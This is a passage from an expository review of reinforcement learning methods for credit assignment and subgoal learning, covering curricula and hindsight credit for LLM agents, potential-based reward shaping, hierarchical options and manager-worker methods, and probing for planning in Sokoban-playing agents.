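AIME problems come with no such list, so the improvement on them is better evidence, though carrying results forward would help there too. The AIME problems that the model solved only after training had longer sequences of dependent operations than those it could solve before (10.3 against 6.75 on average), but fewer parallel operations (4.7 against 8). One would expect this pattern from practice on linear chains, but the model solved too few problems for it to be more than suggestive.

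### Starting near the end

A curriculum can also shorten the task by starting the agent partway through. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start the agent near the end of a successful run of each training task. Once it succeeds often enough from there (60% of the time in their household tasks, 78% in their shopping tasks), they move the start three actions earlier. In the locked room, the agent would first start a few steps from the prize with the door already open. By the time it started without the key, it would only have to learn to get the key, because it could already do the rest.

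Du and colleagues call the situations from which the current policy is reliable its *capability region*:

$$\mathbb{C}_\eta(\pi) = \{c : p_\pi(c) \ge \eta\}$$

Here $p_\pi(c)$ is the probability of completing the task from situation $c$, and $\eta$ is the required reliability. The edge of this region may be only a few actions from the agent's starting point, even if the goal is far away.

The only reward still comes at the end, but the method credits the opening and the finish of each attempt separately. From each starting point, the agent makes eight short openings, and from every distinct position they reach, it tries twice to finish the task. An opening gets credit for the success rate from the position it reached, minus the average over all eight openings. A finish gets credit relative to the other finish from the same position. Suppose three openings end with the key in hand and always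 lead to success, while the other five end without it and always fail. The average is 0.375, so the three get +0.625 and the five get −0.375, which favors getting the key even though no one named it as a subgoal.

In this reverse stage, however, the agent was largely learning to follow the recorded route. On the shopping tasks, the number of different positions that eight openings reached fell from 4.1 to 2.2 on average. A second, forward stage starts every attempt from the true beginning and gradually lengthens the openings, so that the agent practises in positions the recordings never visited. The number of positions rose to 6.7 and later settled at 4.9. The agent comes closer to choosing subgoals in this stage, because the credit depends on how often the positions it found on its own lead to success.

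Du and colleagues tested the parts separately on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The published success rate for GRPO with the same model is 56.8%. The reverse stage alone reached 68.8%, and adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%. Dividing the credit in the reverse stage raised success to 76.6%, and dividing it in both stages raised it to 80.2%. By these figures, about half of the improvement over GRPO came from changing where the agent started. The method needs a successful run for every training task and an environment that can restart halfway through, which rules out many real tasks.

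### Letting the model judge its own steps

HCAPO, a method from Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, needs neither recorded runs nor a list of milestones. After an attempt, the language model scores its own actions again, this time with the successful outcome added to the prompt. If an action now looks more probable than the attempt's other actions, it gets more credit:

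$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\bar{\pi}_{\text{hind}}},\, 0.8,\, 1.2\right), \qquad Q^{H}_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is the action's score given the outcome, $\bar{\pi}_{\text{hind}}$ is the average score in that attempt, and the clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO standardises $Q^H$ within the group and adds it to the usual GRPO score. Given that the prize lay behind a locked door, a model should assign a higher probability to the step onto the key than to a detour into a corner. The agent scores its own steps, but much of its ability to tell which ones were useful comes from pretraining.

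Because the formula multiplies everything by the final reward $R$, it can divide credit for a success among the steps but gives no credit when all attempts fail. Tan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave too little credit to early preparatory actions, such as walking to a place or opening a container, even though success depended on them. This matters for subgoals, and the discount adds to the problem. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an action ten steps before the end starts with 40% less credit than the last one. Averaging each step's credit with that of the next raised success on household tasks from 91.4% to 96.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for the smaller one.

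Both HCAPO and the reverse-to-forward curriculum have results on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 in two sizes, with HCAPO in its basic form:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
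| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

Both groups copied their GRPO results from the same earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so both gains are measured against a single set of baseline runs. Tan and colleagues kept that paper's settings and showed the agent only its last two steps. Du and colleagues kept the whole history in the prompt, so some of the curriculum's lead may come from the longer memory. They did run their own baselines to measure efficiency, and their method outperformed those baselines after the same number of environment steps.

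Tan and colleagues varied the weight on HCAPO's hindsight term, using the smaller model on ALFWorld. Success rose from 72.8% at a weight of 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1. Setting the weight to 0 removes both the model's judgement and the discount, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also unclear why HCAPO's shopping attempts shrank to about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 under GRPO. The model may have recognised wasted steps, but the discount also favours short attempts.

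### When a reward for the key changes the best policy

So far the only reward for success has come at the end. Milestone rewards bring the risk that collecting them pays better than finishing.

Suppose the agent in the locked room gets a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. The twelve-move route is still the best policy, since it passes the key anyway. Now suppose the door is already open and the direct route to the prize takes eight moves. The direct route is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.478, while the twelve-move route past the key is worth $0.9^{11} + 0.9^4 \times 0.2$, or about 0.445. The direct route is still slightly better, but with any bonus above about 0.25, the best policy is to fetch the key even though the agent doesn't need it.

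If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again for another bonus, even a bonus of 0.2 is too large. Repeating this forever is worth 1.05, counted from the first pickup, while picking up the key once and going on to the prize is worth 0.68. The designer has then built into the reward the mistake of treating a means as an end.

*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that represent progress. The agent receives the change in potential on top of its ordinary reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the formula, which they credit to Andrew Ng:

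$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

They also prove that shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\tilde{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

In the room, let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. Picking up the key now earns $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Each further move with the key costs 0.02, and dropping it costs 0.2. If the agent drops the key one move after picking it up, the discounted cost is 0.18, which cancels the gain exactly. The gains and costs on the way to the prize cancel too. Over an episode of $T$ moves, the shaping terms always add up to

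$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

which is zero in this example whatever the agent does in between. With the door open, fetching the key brings no net bonus, and the direct route remains the best.

This cancellation also limits how much strict shaping can help. If a method scores a whole attempt by its total discounted reward, an attempt that found the key and then failed gets the same score as one that never found it. Shaping helps methods that learn value estimates along the way, because it is equivalent to starting those estimates at the potential. Progressive point matching also rewards differences in progress, but it doesn't cancel the final count, so an unfinished attempt can still earn reward.

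Shaping also doesn't determine which goal the agent learns, because an agent that values keys for their own sake does just as well in rooms that always require the key.

### Milestones written by a larger model

Wang and colleagues use a looser form of shaping in MiRA, a method for training agents to use websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one in training, writes four subgoals for each task. If the task is to create a public coding project and add three members, the subgoals are to open the new-project page, enter the name and visibility, create the project and add the members. Gemini also checks which subgoals each attempt completed. From successful attempts, a separate network learns to estimate progress $P$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward becomes

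$$r' = r + \alpha\left[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right], \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

Unlike strict shaping, this formula has no discount factor, and the agent keeps its progress credit when the episode ends. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shaping's guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged no longer holds. Ignoring discounting, a full success earns about 1.3, and an attempt that stalls three quarters of the way earns about 0.2. Finishing still earns far more, but as with point matching, guaranteed partial progress can be worth more than a risky attempt at the whole task. Here that happens if the risky attempt succeeds less than about 17% of the time and otherwise earns nothing.

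Gemma3-12B solved 6.4% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, which cover five kinds of website, and 30.9% after learning to imitate demonstrations. Further training of the imitation-trained model raised this to 35.1% with WebRL, a reinforcement learning method with final rewards and its own curriculum, and to 43.0% with MiRA. Removing the progress network from MiRA lowered its result to about 35%, so the milestones added about 13 solved tasks. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement over the original model.

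They mainly helped the agent get through the middle of a task. The share of attempts that got stuck repeating the same actions was about 33% after imitation, 25% with WebRL and 21% with MiRA. The share that ended with a wrong answer or on the wrong page rose to about 31%.

The larger model chose the subgoals, but about 40% of the successful attempts in a validation set skipped at least one, so the milestones encouraged progress without requiring a set route. Wang and colleagues note that when an agent can't reach the first milestone, training falls back to the final reward alone.

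### What plain final rewards miss at a given budget

Part of the gap comes from how training uses the final reward. In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ScienceWorld, a text environment for school science experiments. After imitating worked plans, the model solved 76.3% of tasks from the familiar set and 77.7% from an unfamiliar set. Further training with GRPO lowered these figures to 69.9% and 64.4%. Their method, BPO, instead followed imitation with a short-to-long curriculum of tasks and plans written by another model. The agent then attempted tasks and was trained to imitate its successes, with the final reward used only to select them. BPO reached 83.2% and 85.2%, of which this last stage contributed 3.8 and 5.5 points. The final reward therefore contained useful information that GRPO had not used, even though imitating a whole successful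 attempt reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones.

In *h1* and the reverse-to-forward method, agents get no reward for reaching subgoals, yet they learn long tasks once they begin with versions they can often complete. Final rewards can therefore teach intermediate steps if the agent succeeds often enough. The curricula suggest that plain final-reward training, at the budgets in these experiments, gives agents too little successful practice at the later parts of a task.

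A bigger budget doesn't necessarily fix this. In *h1*, the control that spent the curriculum's compute on single problems remained poor at chains, and in the MiRA experiments, training without milestones levelled off at around 35%. Extra compute was more useful within a curriculum. *h1* used fewer long examples but more training to match the accuracy of an even mix of lengths. None of these experiments shows what a much larger budget would do for final rewards alone, and the budgets don't include everything the methods needed. The *h1* controls had equal compute, but MiRA also relied on Gemini to write and check milestones, and the reverse curriculum relied on successful runs obtained beforehand.

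The gap therefore mostly measures how much outside guidance helps. That guidance came from an ordered list in *h1*, recorded runs in the reverse curriculum, a larger model in MiRA and the agent's own pretraining in HCAPO. The forward stage of the reverse curriculum, which comes after the recordings have been used, comes closest to testing whether an agent can find useful intermediate positions from final rewards. Dividing the credit in that stage added 3.6 percentage points on WebShop.

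## What hierarchical reinforcement learning found about learning subgoals from task reward

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the agent chooses the next subgoal and another part decides how to reach it. Researchers have tried to train both parts from the task's reward alone, without milestones, recorded runs or lists of steps. If a reward for the whole task favours useful subgoals, the first part should learn to choose them, and experimenters can check whether it does because the subgoals are explicit.

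### Options and a shorter horizon

Much of this research uses options, in the framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). An option has three parts:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}_o,\ \pi_o,\ \beta_o \rangle$$

The *initiation set* $\mathcal{I}_o$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi_o$ picks actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state $s$. A high-level policy chooses an option, the agent follows it until it stops, and the high-level policy chooses again.

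In the locked room, a designer might supply three options: go to the key, go to the door and go to the prize. "Go to the key" can start wherever the agent lacks the key, and it stops once the agent has it. The twelve moves then become three decisions. An option that runs for $\tau$ moves and stops in state $s'$ has the value

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1}R_{t+\tau} + \gamma^{\tau}V(s')\right]$$

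With $\gamma = 0.9$, the position at the door is worth $0.9^2$, or 0.81. The door is four moves from the key, so the position with the key is worth $0.9^4 \times 0.81$, about 0.53. The starting square is worth $0.9^5$ times that, about 0.31. These are the same values as before, but they took three calculations instead of twelve. If each successful run carries value back by one decision, the starting square gets its value after three runs instead of twelve.

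A short sequence of decisions is also easier to find by chance. An agent choosing at random gets the three options in the right order once in 27 tries on average, but produces the exact twelve-move route from four possible moves only once in about 17 million. Klissarov and colleagues add that an agent planning with options applies its model of the world fewer times to look equally far ahead, so the model's errors accumulate less.

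But a designer who supplies these options has already divided up the task. Most early methods for automatically learning options first looked for useful states and then trained a policy to reach each one. In the worst case, learning to reach one of these states takes as much data as solving the whole task.

### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed the separate search for subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and every option can start in any state. The agent learns the options' policies, their termination conditions and the high-level policy together from the task reward.

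The *intra-option gradient* trains the options' policies:

$$\sum_{s,o} d(s,o)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policies' parameters, and $d(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while running option $o$, with later visits counting for less. $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, including rewards that come after the option ends. The formula is the ordinary policy gradient with the current option added to the state. Each of an option's actions gets credit for its effect on the whole task, not for reaching an endpoint specific to that option.

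The rule for stopping comes from the value of arriving in a state $s'$ while an option is running:

$$U(o,s') = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

$Q(s',o)$ is the value of carrying on with the option, and $V(s')$ is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. Raising $\beta_o(s')$ shifts weight from the first to the second, so it helps only if $V$ is larger. The *termination gradient* follows from this:

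$$-\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

where $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination conditions, and $d$ now counts arrivals. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key. Carrying on with the current option is worth 0.40, and choosing again is worth 0.53. The advantage $A$ is −0.13, so the update makes the option more likely to stop there. In the opposite case, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, an option that is worth more than a fresh choice becomes less likely to stop and so lasts longer.

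Bacon and colleagues trained agents with eight options on four Atari games. In three of them, the agents outscored the original DQN, a deep learning agent that chooses single actions. When the researchers allowed only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. The reward had taught the options different behaviours, but neither option corresponds to a subgoal like fetching the key.

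### Managers and workers

Manager-worker methods give subgoals a more definite form. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agent into a Manager, which sets goals, and a Worker, which chooses actions. The Manager turns each observation into an internal state $s_t$, a list of numbers that it learns to compute. Its goal $g_t$ is a direction in which that state should change over the next $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments. The Worker earns a reward for moving the state in the requested directions:

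$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\ g_{t-i}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the state has moved exactly in the requested direction and −1 when it has moved the opposite way. The Worker also receives the task reward, but the Manager learns from the task reward alone:

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\left(s_{t+c} - s_t,\ g_t(\theta)\right)$$

$A^M_t$ is the return minus the return that the Manager predicted. If the return was higher than predicted, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved, and if it was lower, the update turns the goal away from that direction.

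Vezhnevets and colleagues block the Worker's gradients from reaching the Manager because, they argue, the goals would otherwise become internal variables with no meaning as goals. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the states that best matched the Manager's goals were recognisable waypoints. Nobody had specified those waypoints, so this is some evidence that task reward can teach the choice of intermediate states. However, the design already guaranteed that the agent would have subgoals and look ten steps ahead.

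HIRO, a later method, uses a simpler reward. Its goal is a desired change in the state, and the worker loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

As the worker improves, it responds differently to the same goal, so the manager learns from outdated records of what that goal achieves. HIRO corrects for this by relabeling the goals in its stored experience.

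Both methods still train the manager on the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a manager with sparse rewards may learn poorly and set goals that don't help the worker progress. Hierarchy therefore helps with the shortage of successes on long tasks only if setting goals, even bad ones, leads the agent to the reward sooner.

### Why one task does not favour subgoals

Option-critic agents often fail to learn a useful hierarchy. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the high-level policy commonly either switches options at every step, so each option amounts to a single action, or uses one option for the whole task.

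The locked room example shows why. An agent with three options reaches the prize in twelve moves, and its starting square is worth 0.31. An agent whose options each last one move can take the same route and earn the same return, as can an agent with a single option that runs from start to finish. The task's reward therefore cannot distinguish these agents, just as it cannot distinguish an agent whose goal is to get keys from one whose goal is to get the prize.

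In any task where the agent observes the full state, a policy that picks a single action at each step can be optimal, so options aren't needed to maximise return. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained to maximise return tend to disappear in the long run. Options can also make the best policy unreachable. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

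The termination gradient makes this worse. If the high-level policy always picks the best available option, then $V(s')$ is the highest of the options' values, and the current option's advantage can never be positive. The update can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. When the current option is the best, its advantage should be zero, but small errors in the estimates will sometimes make another option look better, and each such error makes the current option more likely to stop.

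The single-option outcome probably has a different cause. Each option's policy can in principle learn the whole task. If one option performs better than the others early in training, the high-level policy chooses it more often, so it gets more training and its advantage grows.

Despite these failures, the agent can still learn the intermediate steps. An agent whose options all last one move still fetches the key before going to the door, but it has no separate behaviour for fetching keys that it could reuse elsewhere. Option-critic's failures are therefore evidence about whether one task's reward produces reusable parts, not about whether it can produce a policy that takes the right steps in the right order.

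### Charging for each decision

Bacon and colleagues kept their options from shrinking by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave this fix a justification. Options can't improve on the best policy, but they can make it cheaper to compute. An agent with limited time benefits from deciding once and then following through. They therefore charge the agent a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ each time it switches options. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average cost per step is

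$$(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of $\eta$ per step, and one that continues 90% of the time incurs about $0.11\eta$. The termination gradient uses $A + \eta$ in place of $A$, so the agent keeps its current option unless an alternative is better by more than $\eta$.

Harb and colleagues showed the effect in Amidar, an Atari game where the player moves along a grid. Without the cost, the options soon stopped at every step. With it, the agent kept one option for long stretches and switched at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction. The cost affected scores less consistently. This table gives the final scores for some of the settings they tried. In some settings, the agent considered only the immediate cost of a switch, and in others it also predicted the cost of later switches.

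| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.02, immediate cost only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03, immediate cost only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.01, later costs included | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.025, later costs included | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

When the agent counted only the immediate penalty, a penalty of 0.02 beat no penalty in all four games. When it also counted later penalties, a penalty of 0.01 did worse than no penalty in three of them. The right value also depends on the size of the game's rewards, since the same penalty matters less when rewards are larger. Klissarov and colleagues list choosing this value as an unsolved problem, along with degeneracy in general.

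The deliberation cost also favors options that last longer, whether or not they are useful. In the locked room, an agent with one-move options switches eleven times, one with three useful options switches twice, and one with a single option for everything never switches. The deliberation cost correctly ranks the three options above the one-move options, but it wrongly ranks the single option above both. In Harb and colleagues' network, each option was only a linear layer on top of shared features, which may have kept any one option from playing the whole game by itself.

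### Where the benefit of hierarchy came from

By 2019, hierarchical agents were solving simulated robot tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigated the reasons for this difference, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In AntMaze, the ant had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it had to push a block out of the way to reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it had to push a small block to a given place.

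Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO, a variant of it and an options method for ten million steps, with five runs of each. The high-level policy made a new decision every ten steps. To simplify the analysis, they decided in advance that HIRO's goals would be changes in the ant's horizontal position, so the agent had to learn where to go but not that places were the right kind of subgoal.

They tested four common explanations for hierarchy's success:

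- **Longer steps in training.** The high-level policy makes fewer decisions per episode, so rewards reach early decisions faster.
- **Longer steps in exploration.** An agent that commits to a direction for several steps covers more ground than one that changes its mind at every step.
- **More meaningful actions in training.** It is easier to learn the value of moving two metres north than the value of a force on one joint.
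- **More meaningful actions in exploration.** Trying random destinations reveals more than making random movements of the joints.

Nachum and colleagues first varied how many steps each high-level decision lasted, separately for training and for exploration. In training, the number hardly mattered as long as it was more than one, and using more than one was crucial only in AntMaze and AntPush. In exploration, longer decisions tended to help on every task except AntMaze. But a hierarchical agent that explored with one-step decisions often still made some progress, while non-hierarchical agents made almost none, so decision length couldn't explain the whole difference between them.

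They then trained an ordinary agent, called a *shadow agent*, alongside HIRO. It had no high-level policy and controlled the ant's joints directly. About 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze. If hierarchy made the tasks easier to learn, it should have fallen further behind, even with good data. The shadow agent did best with *multi-step rewards*, which update each value using the next few rewards (three, in the best case) instead of one. An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's data made almost no progress.

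This left exploration as the most likely explanation, and Nachum and colleagues tested it with two methods that have no high-level policy. *Explore & Exploit* trains one agent to maximise the task reward and another to reach randomly generated goals, and alternates between them while collecting data. *Switching Ensemble* trains five agents on the task reward and switches among them at random. Both methods performed about as well as the hierarchical agents on every task but one, which was AntBlockMaze for Explore & Exploit and AntPush for Switching Ensemble. Both generally did better when they kept the same agent in control for several steps.

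So hierarchy helped on these tasks mostly by making rewards easier to find, rather than by improving how agents learned from them. Using separate networks for separate policies also helped, with or without a hierarchy. The most informative task about subgoals is AntPush, where the ant must move an obstacle that has no value in itself. Both the shadow agent and Explore & Exploit learned to do this with a single policy over joint movements. An agent with enough successful experience can apparently learn a necessary intermediate step from the task reward, without a built-in mechanism for subgoals. But each agent trained on one task with one layout, so it may have learned a fixed manoeuvre rather than a general habit of clearing obstacles.

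Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tested. The high-level decisions in those designs all had a fixed length, and they noted that sparser rewards might require other ways of exploring. They also didn't test transfer, the main reason for wanting reusable subgoals.

Later work has added to this picture without overturning it. Director, a manager-worker agent from 2022, learns a model of its environment and can turn its goals into images that people can inspect. According to Klissarov and colleagues, it performs well across a wide range of environments. Researchers have also built options specifically for exploration, based on how an environment's states connect. These options have helped agents adapt when both the goal and the layout change. Because the options don't come from task reward, their success supports Nachum and colleagues' point about exploration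 more than the idea that reward itself teaches subgoals.

### When the goal moves

Bacon and colleagues ran the best-known transfer test of options learned from reward. Their agent moved around a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, starting each episode in a random square. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so only the outcome was rewarded. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. The goal was in the east doorway for the first 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in the lower right room.

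Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that chose single actions, after learning the original task about as quickly. Whether it had four or eight options, they were more likely to stop near doorways, which are natural subgoals because every route between rooms passes through one. However, the original goal was itself in a doorway, so reaching at least one of these places had earned reward directly.

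Only the goal changed, while the walls, the doorways, the moves, their chance of failure and the form of the reward stayed the same. The agent also kept learning after the change, so the test measured how fast it recovered, not whether it could choose the right subgoals straight away. An agent could do well because it already knew how to get from room to room. That transfer within the same environment is useful, but it isn't evidence that the agent would look for doorways in a new building.

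Klissarov and colleagues cite several later studies in which option-critic's options transferred in harder settings, including simulated locomotion and three-dimensional navigation. The agent in these experiments usually learns one task and then faces a version with some component changed. An option can transfer to places the agent has never visited if it aims for a change, such as moving one room to the left, rather than for a particular state, which would tie it to the place where the agent learned it.

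### Many tasks and limited computation

If a single task gives no reason to prefer subgoals, several related tasks might. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, show how. They define the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest, on average, to find good behaviour across a whole set of tasks. For each candidate hierarchy, they ask what fraction of all the policies it allows would solve every task:

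$$p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{hierarchy}) = \prod_i \frac{1}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of choices available at each decision that the solutions fix. When the agent reuses an option in another task, the decisions inside that option don't count again.

Suppose a doorway is five steps away and the agent has three possible moves at each step. In one task that leads through the doorway, the agent must find the only correct sequence of moves to it among $3^5$, or 243. If the agent also has an option for going to the doorway, it has four choices at the start and must still learn the option's own five moves. That makes $4 \times 243$, or 972, possibilities, so the option makes the search longer for a single task.

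If a second task starts in the same place and leads through the same doorway, an agent that learns each task separately faces $243^2$, or 59,049, combinations. An agent with the option faces $4 \times 4 \times 243$, or 3,888, because it learns the route once and uses it twice. The reduction grows with each additional task that uses the doorway.

Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the highest score also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find a solution by trial and error. In a grid of rooms where the agent may have to travel between any two squares, the best subgoals are the doorways. In their simulation, an agent with options for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no options. An agent with options for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either, which suggests that subgoals help only if they suit the tasks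 the agent will face.

People seem to find good subgoals too. In one experiment, forty participants learned the layout of a small town one location at a time, without seeing a map. The town had two halves joined by a narrow link. The participants knew they would later make deliveries between random locations, and they chose where to put a bus stop they could reach from anywhere. After adjusting for chance, they picked the two locations at the link 4.4 times as often as the others. They chose before making any deliveries, so they can't have learned this by trial and error from the reward for deliveries. Solway and colleagues suggest that people may discover such bottlenecks by learning to predict what comes next.

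*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports that the tasks and rewards people encountered biased the hierarchies they formed, which could help or hurt them on new tasks. Training on a varied set of tasks therefore favours subgoals that suit that set, and those subgoals carry over to new tasks only as far as the new tasks share the structure of the training tasks.

A similar argument applies to learning speed. *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2014) gave the first formal analysis of how much experience an agent needs when it learns with options, and measured how much experience options can save over a lifetime of tasks. Nachum and colleagues explain that bounds on the experience needed improve when the agent has fewer options than actions, or when each option covers several steps. They also warn that such theories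 assume nearly optimal options, which an agent usually doesn't have at the start.

Saving computation is a separate reason to use subgoals, as in Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost, and it is strongest when there are many tasks. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) searches for options that reduce the basic operations needed to plan for a set of tasks. In the four rooms, the options it found were about as efficient as hand-designed options for moving to the rooms' entrances. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* applies the same idea to people, who may accept a slightly worse plan if it is easier to work out. But finding the best options also takes a lot of computation. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2019) shows that choosing the smallest set of options that keeps planning within a given time is NP-hard, so no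 known method solves every large case efficiently.

Klissarov and colleagues compare the choice between discovering a hierarchy and solving a task directly to a choice in writing software. A programmer with unlimited time and only one program to write might do best in assembly language, which controls the machine directly. A library of reusable functions takes extra work to build but saves work across many programs. Discovering a hierarchy can likewise take more experience and computation than solving one task directly, so the agent needs enough later tasks for the savings to make up the difference.

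Some methods apply this argument by training options across many tasks. In MLSH, each task has its own high-level policy, but all tasks share the same options, which are trained so that a new high-level policy can learn a new task quickly. MODAC also learns what each option should aim for and when it should stop, using only rewards from the environment. Both methods favor options that help with several tasks, which can't be determined from a single task's reward. Both need a set of tasks with clear boundaries, and the options they learn suit the kinds of task in that set.

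Solway and colleagues' comparison assumes that an agent without options learns every task from scratch. But a neural network trained on many tasks uses the same parameters for all of them, so it may reuse what it learned about reaching a doorway even if no part of it is an explicit option. Task variety could therefore favour reusable subgoals in ordinary networks too. Some researchers now look for such subgoals inside pretrained sequence models and apply reinforcement learning there.

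## Planning and subgoals found inside game-playing agents

An agent can take the right intermediate steps without a separate part for choosing subgoals. To find out whether such an agent plans, researchers have to look inside its network. They have done this most thoroughly with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game now also used to train language models. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

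*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the main agent studied in this work. Unlike some game-playing programs, DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It is a recurrent network, so it carries internal activity from one move to the next. The best-studied version has three layers and runs them three times, called "ticks", before each move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

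Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It couldn't have done this by memorising routes, but it might have used many rules of thumb instead of planning.

### The rewards in Sokoban

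Sokoban training gives rewards during a level as well as at the end. Bush and colleagues' agent earned 10 for completing a level and 1 each time it pushed a box onto a target. It lost 1 each time it pushed a box off a target and 0.01 at every step. A 30-move solution therefore earned 13.7 before discounting, including 4 for placing the boxes.

So the designers had already specified one subgoal, putting a box on a target. The agent still had to work out which box should go to which target, by what route and in what order, and when to push a box out of the way first. The box reward can even encourage bad choices. Pushing a box onto an adjacent target earns 1 immediately, even if it blocks the corridor to the remaining boxes. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, a completion reward 30 moves away is worth about 4, more than the 1 for the box. If the completion reward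 is more than 75 moves away, it is worth less than 1.

### A three-part test

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The agent doesn't need an explicit model of its environment to make these predictions. They tested for the three conditions by reading plans out of the network, watching how the plans developed, and editing them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

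To read the plans they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". A probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

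$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

and picks the highest. Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square, and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe learns.

A probe has five possible answers with 32 weights each, or only 160 adjustable numbers, which is too few to solve Sokoban levels by itself. Similar probes given the raw board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the network must have already computed much of the answer. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares' activity as well barely helped, so the agent evidently stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

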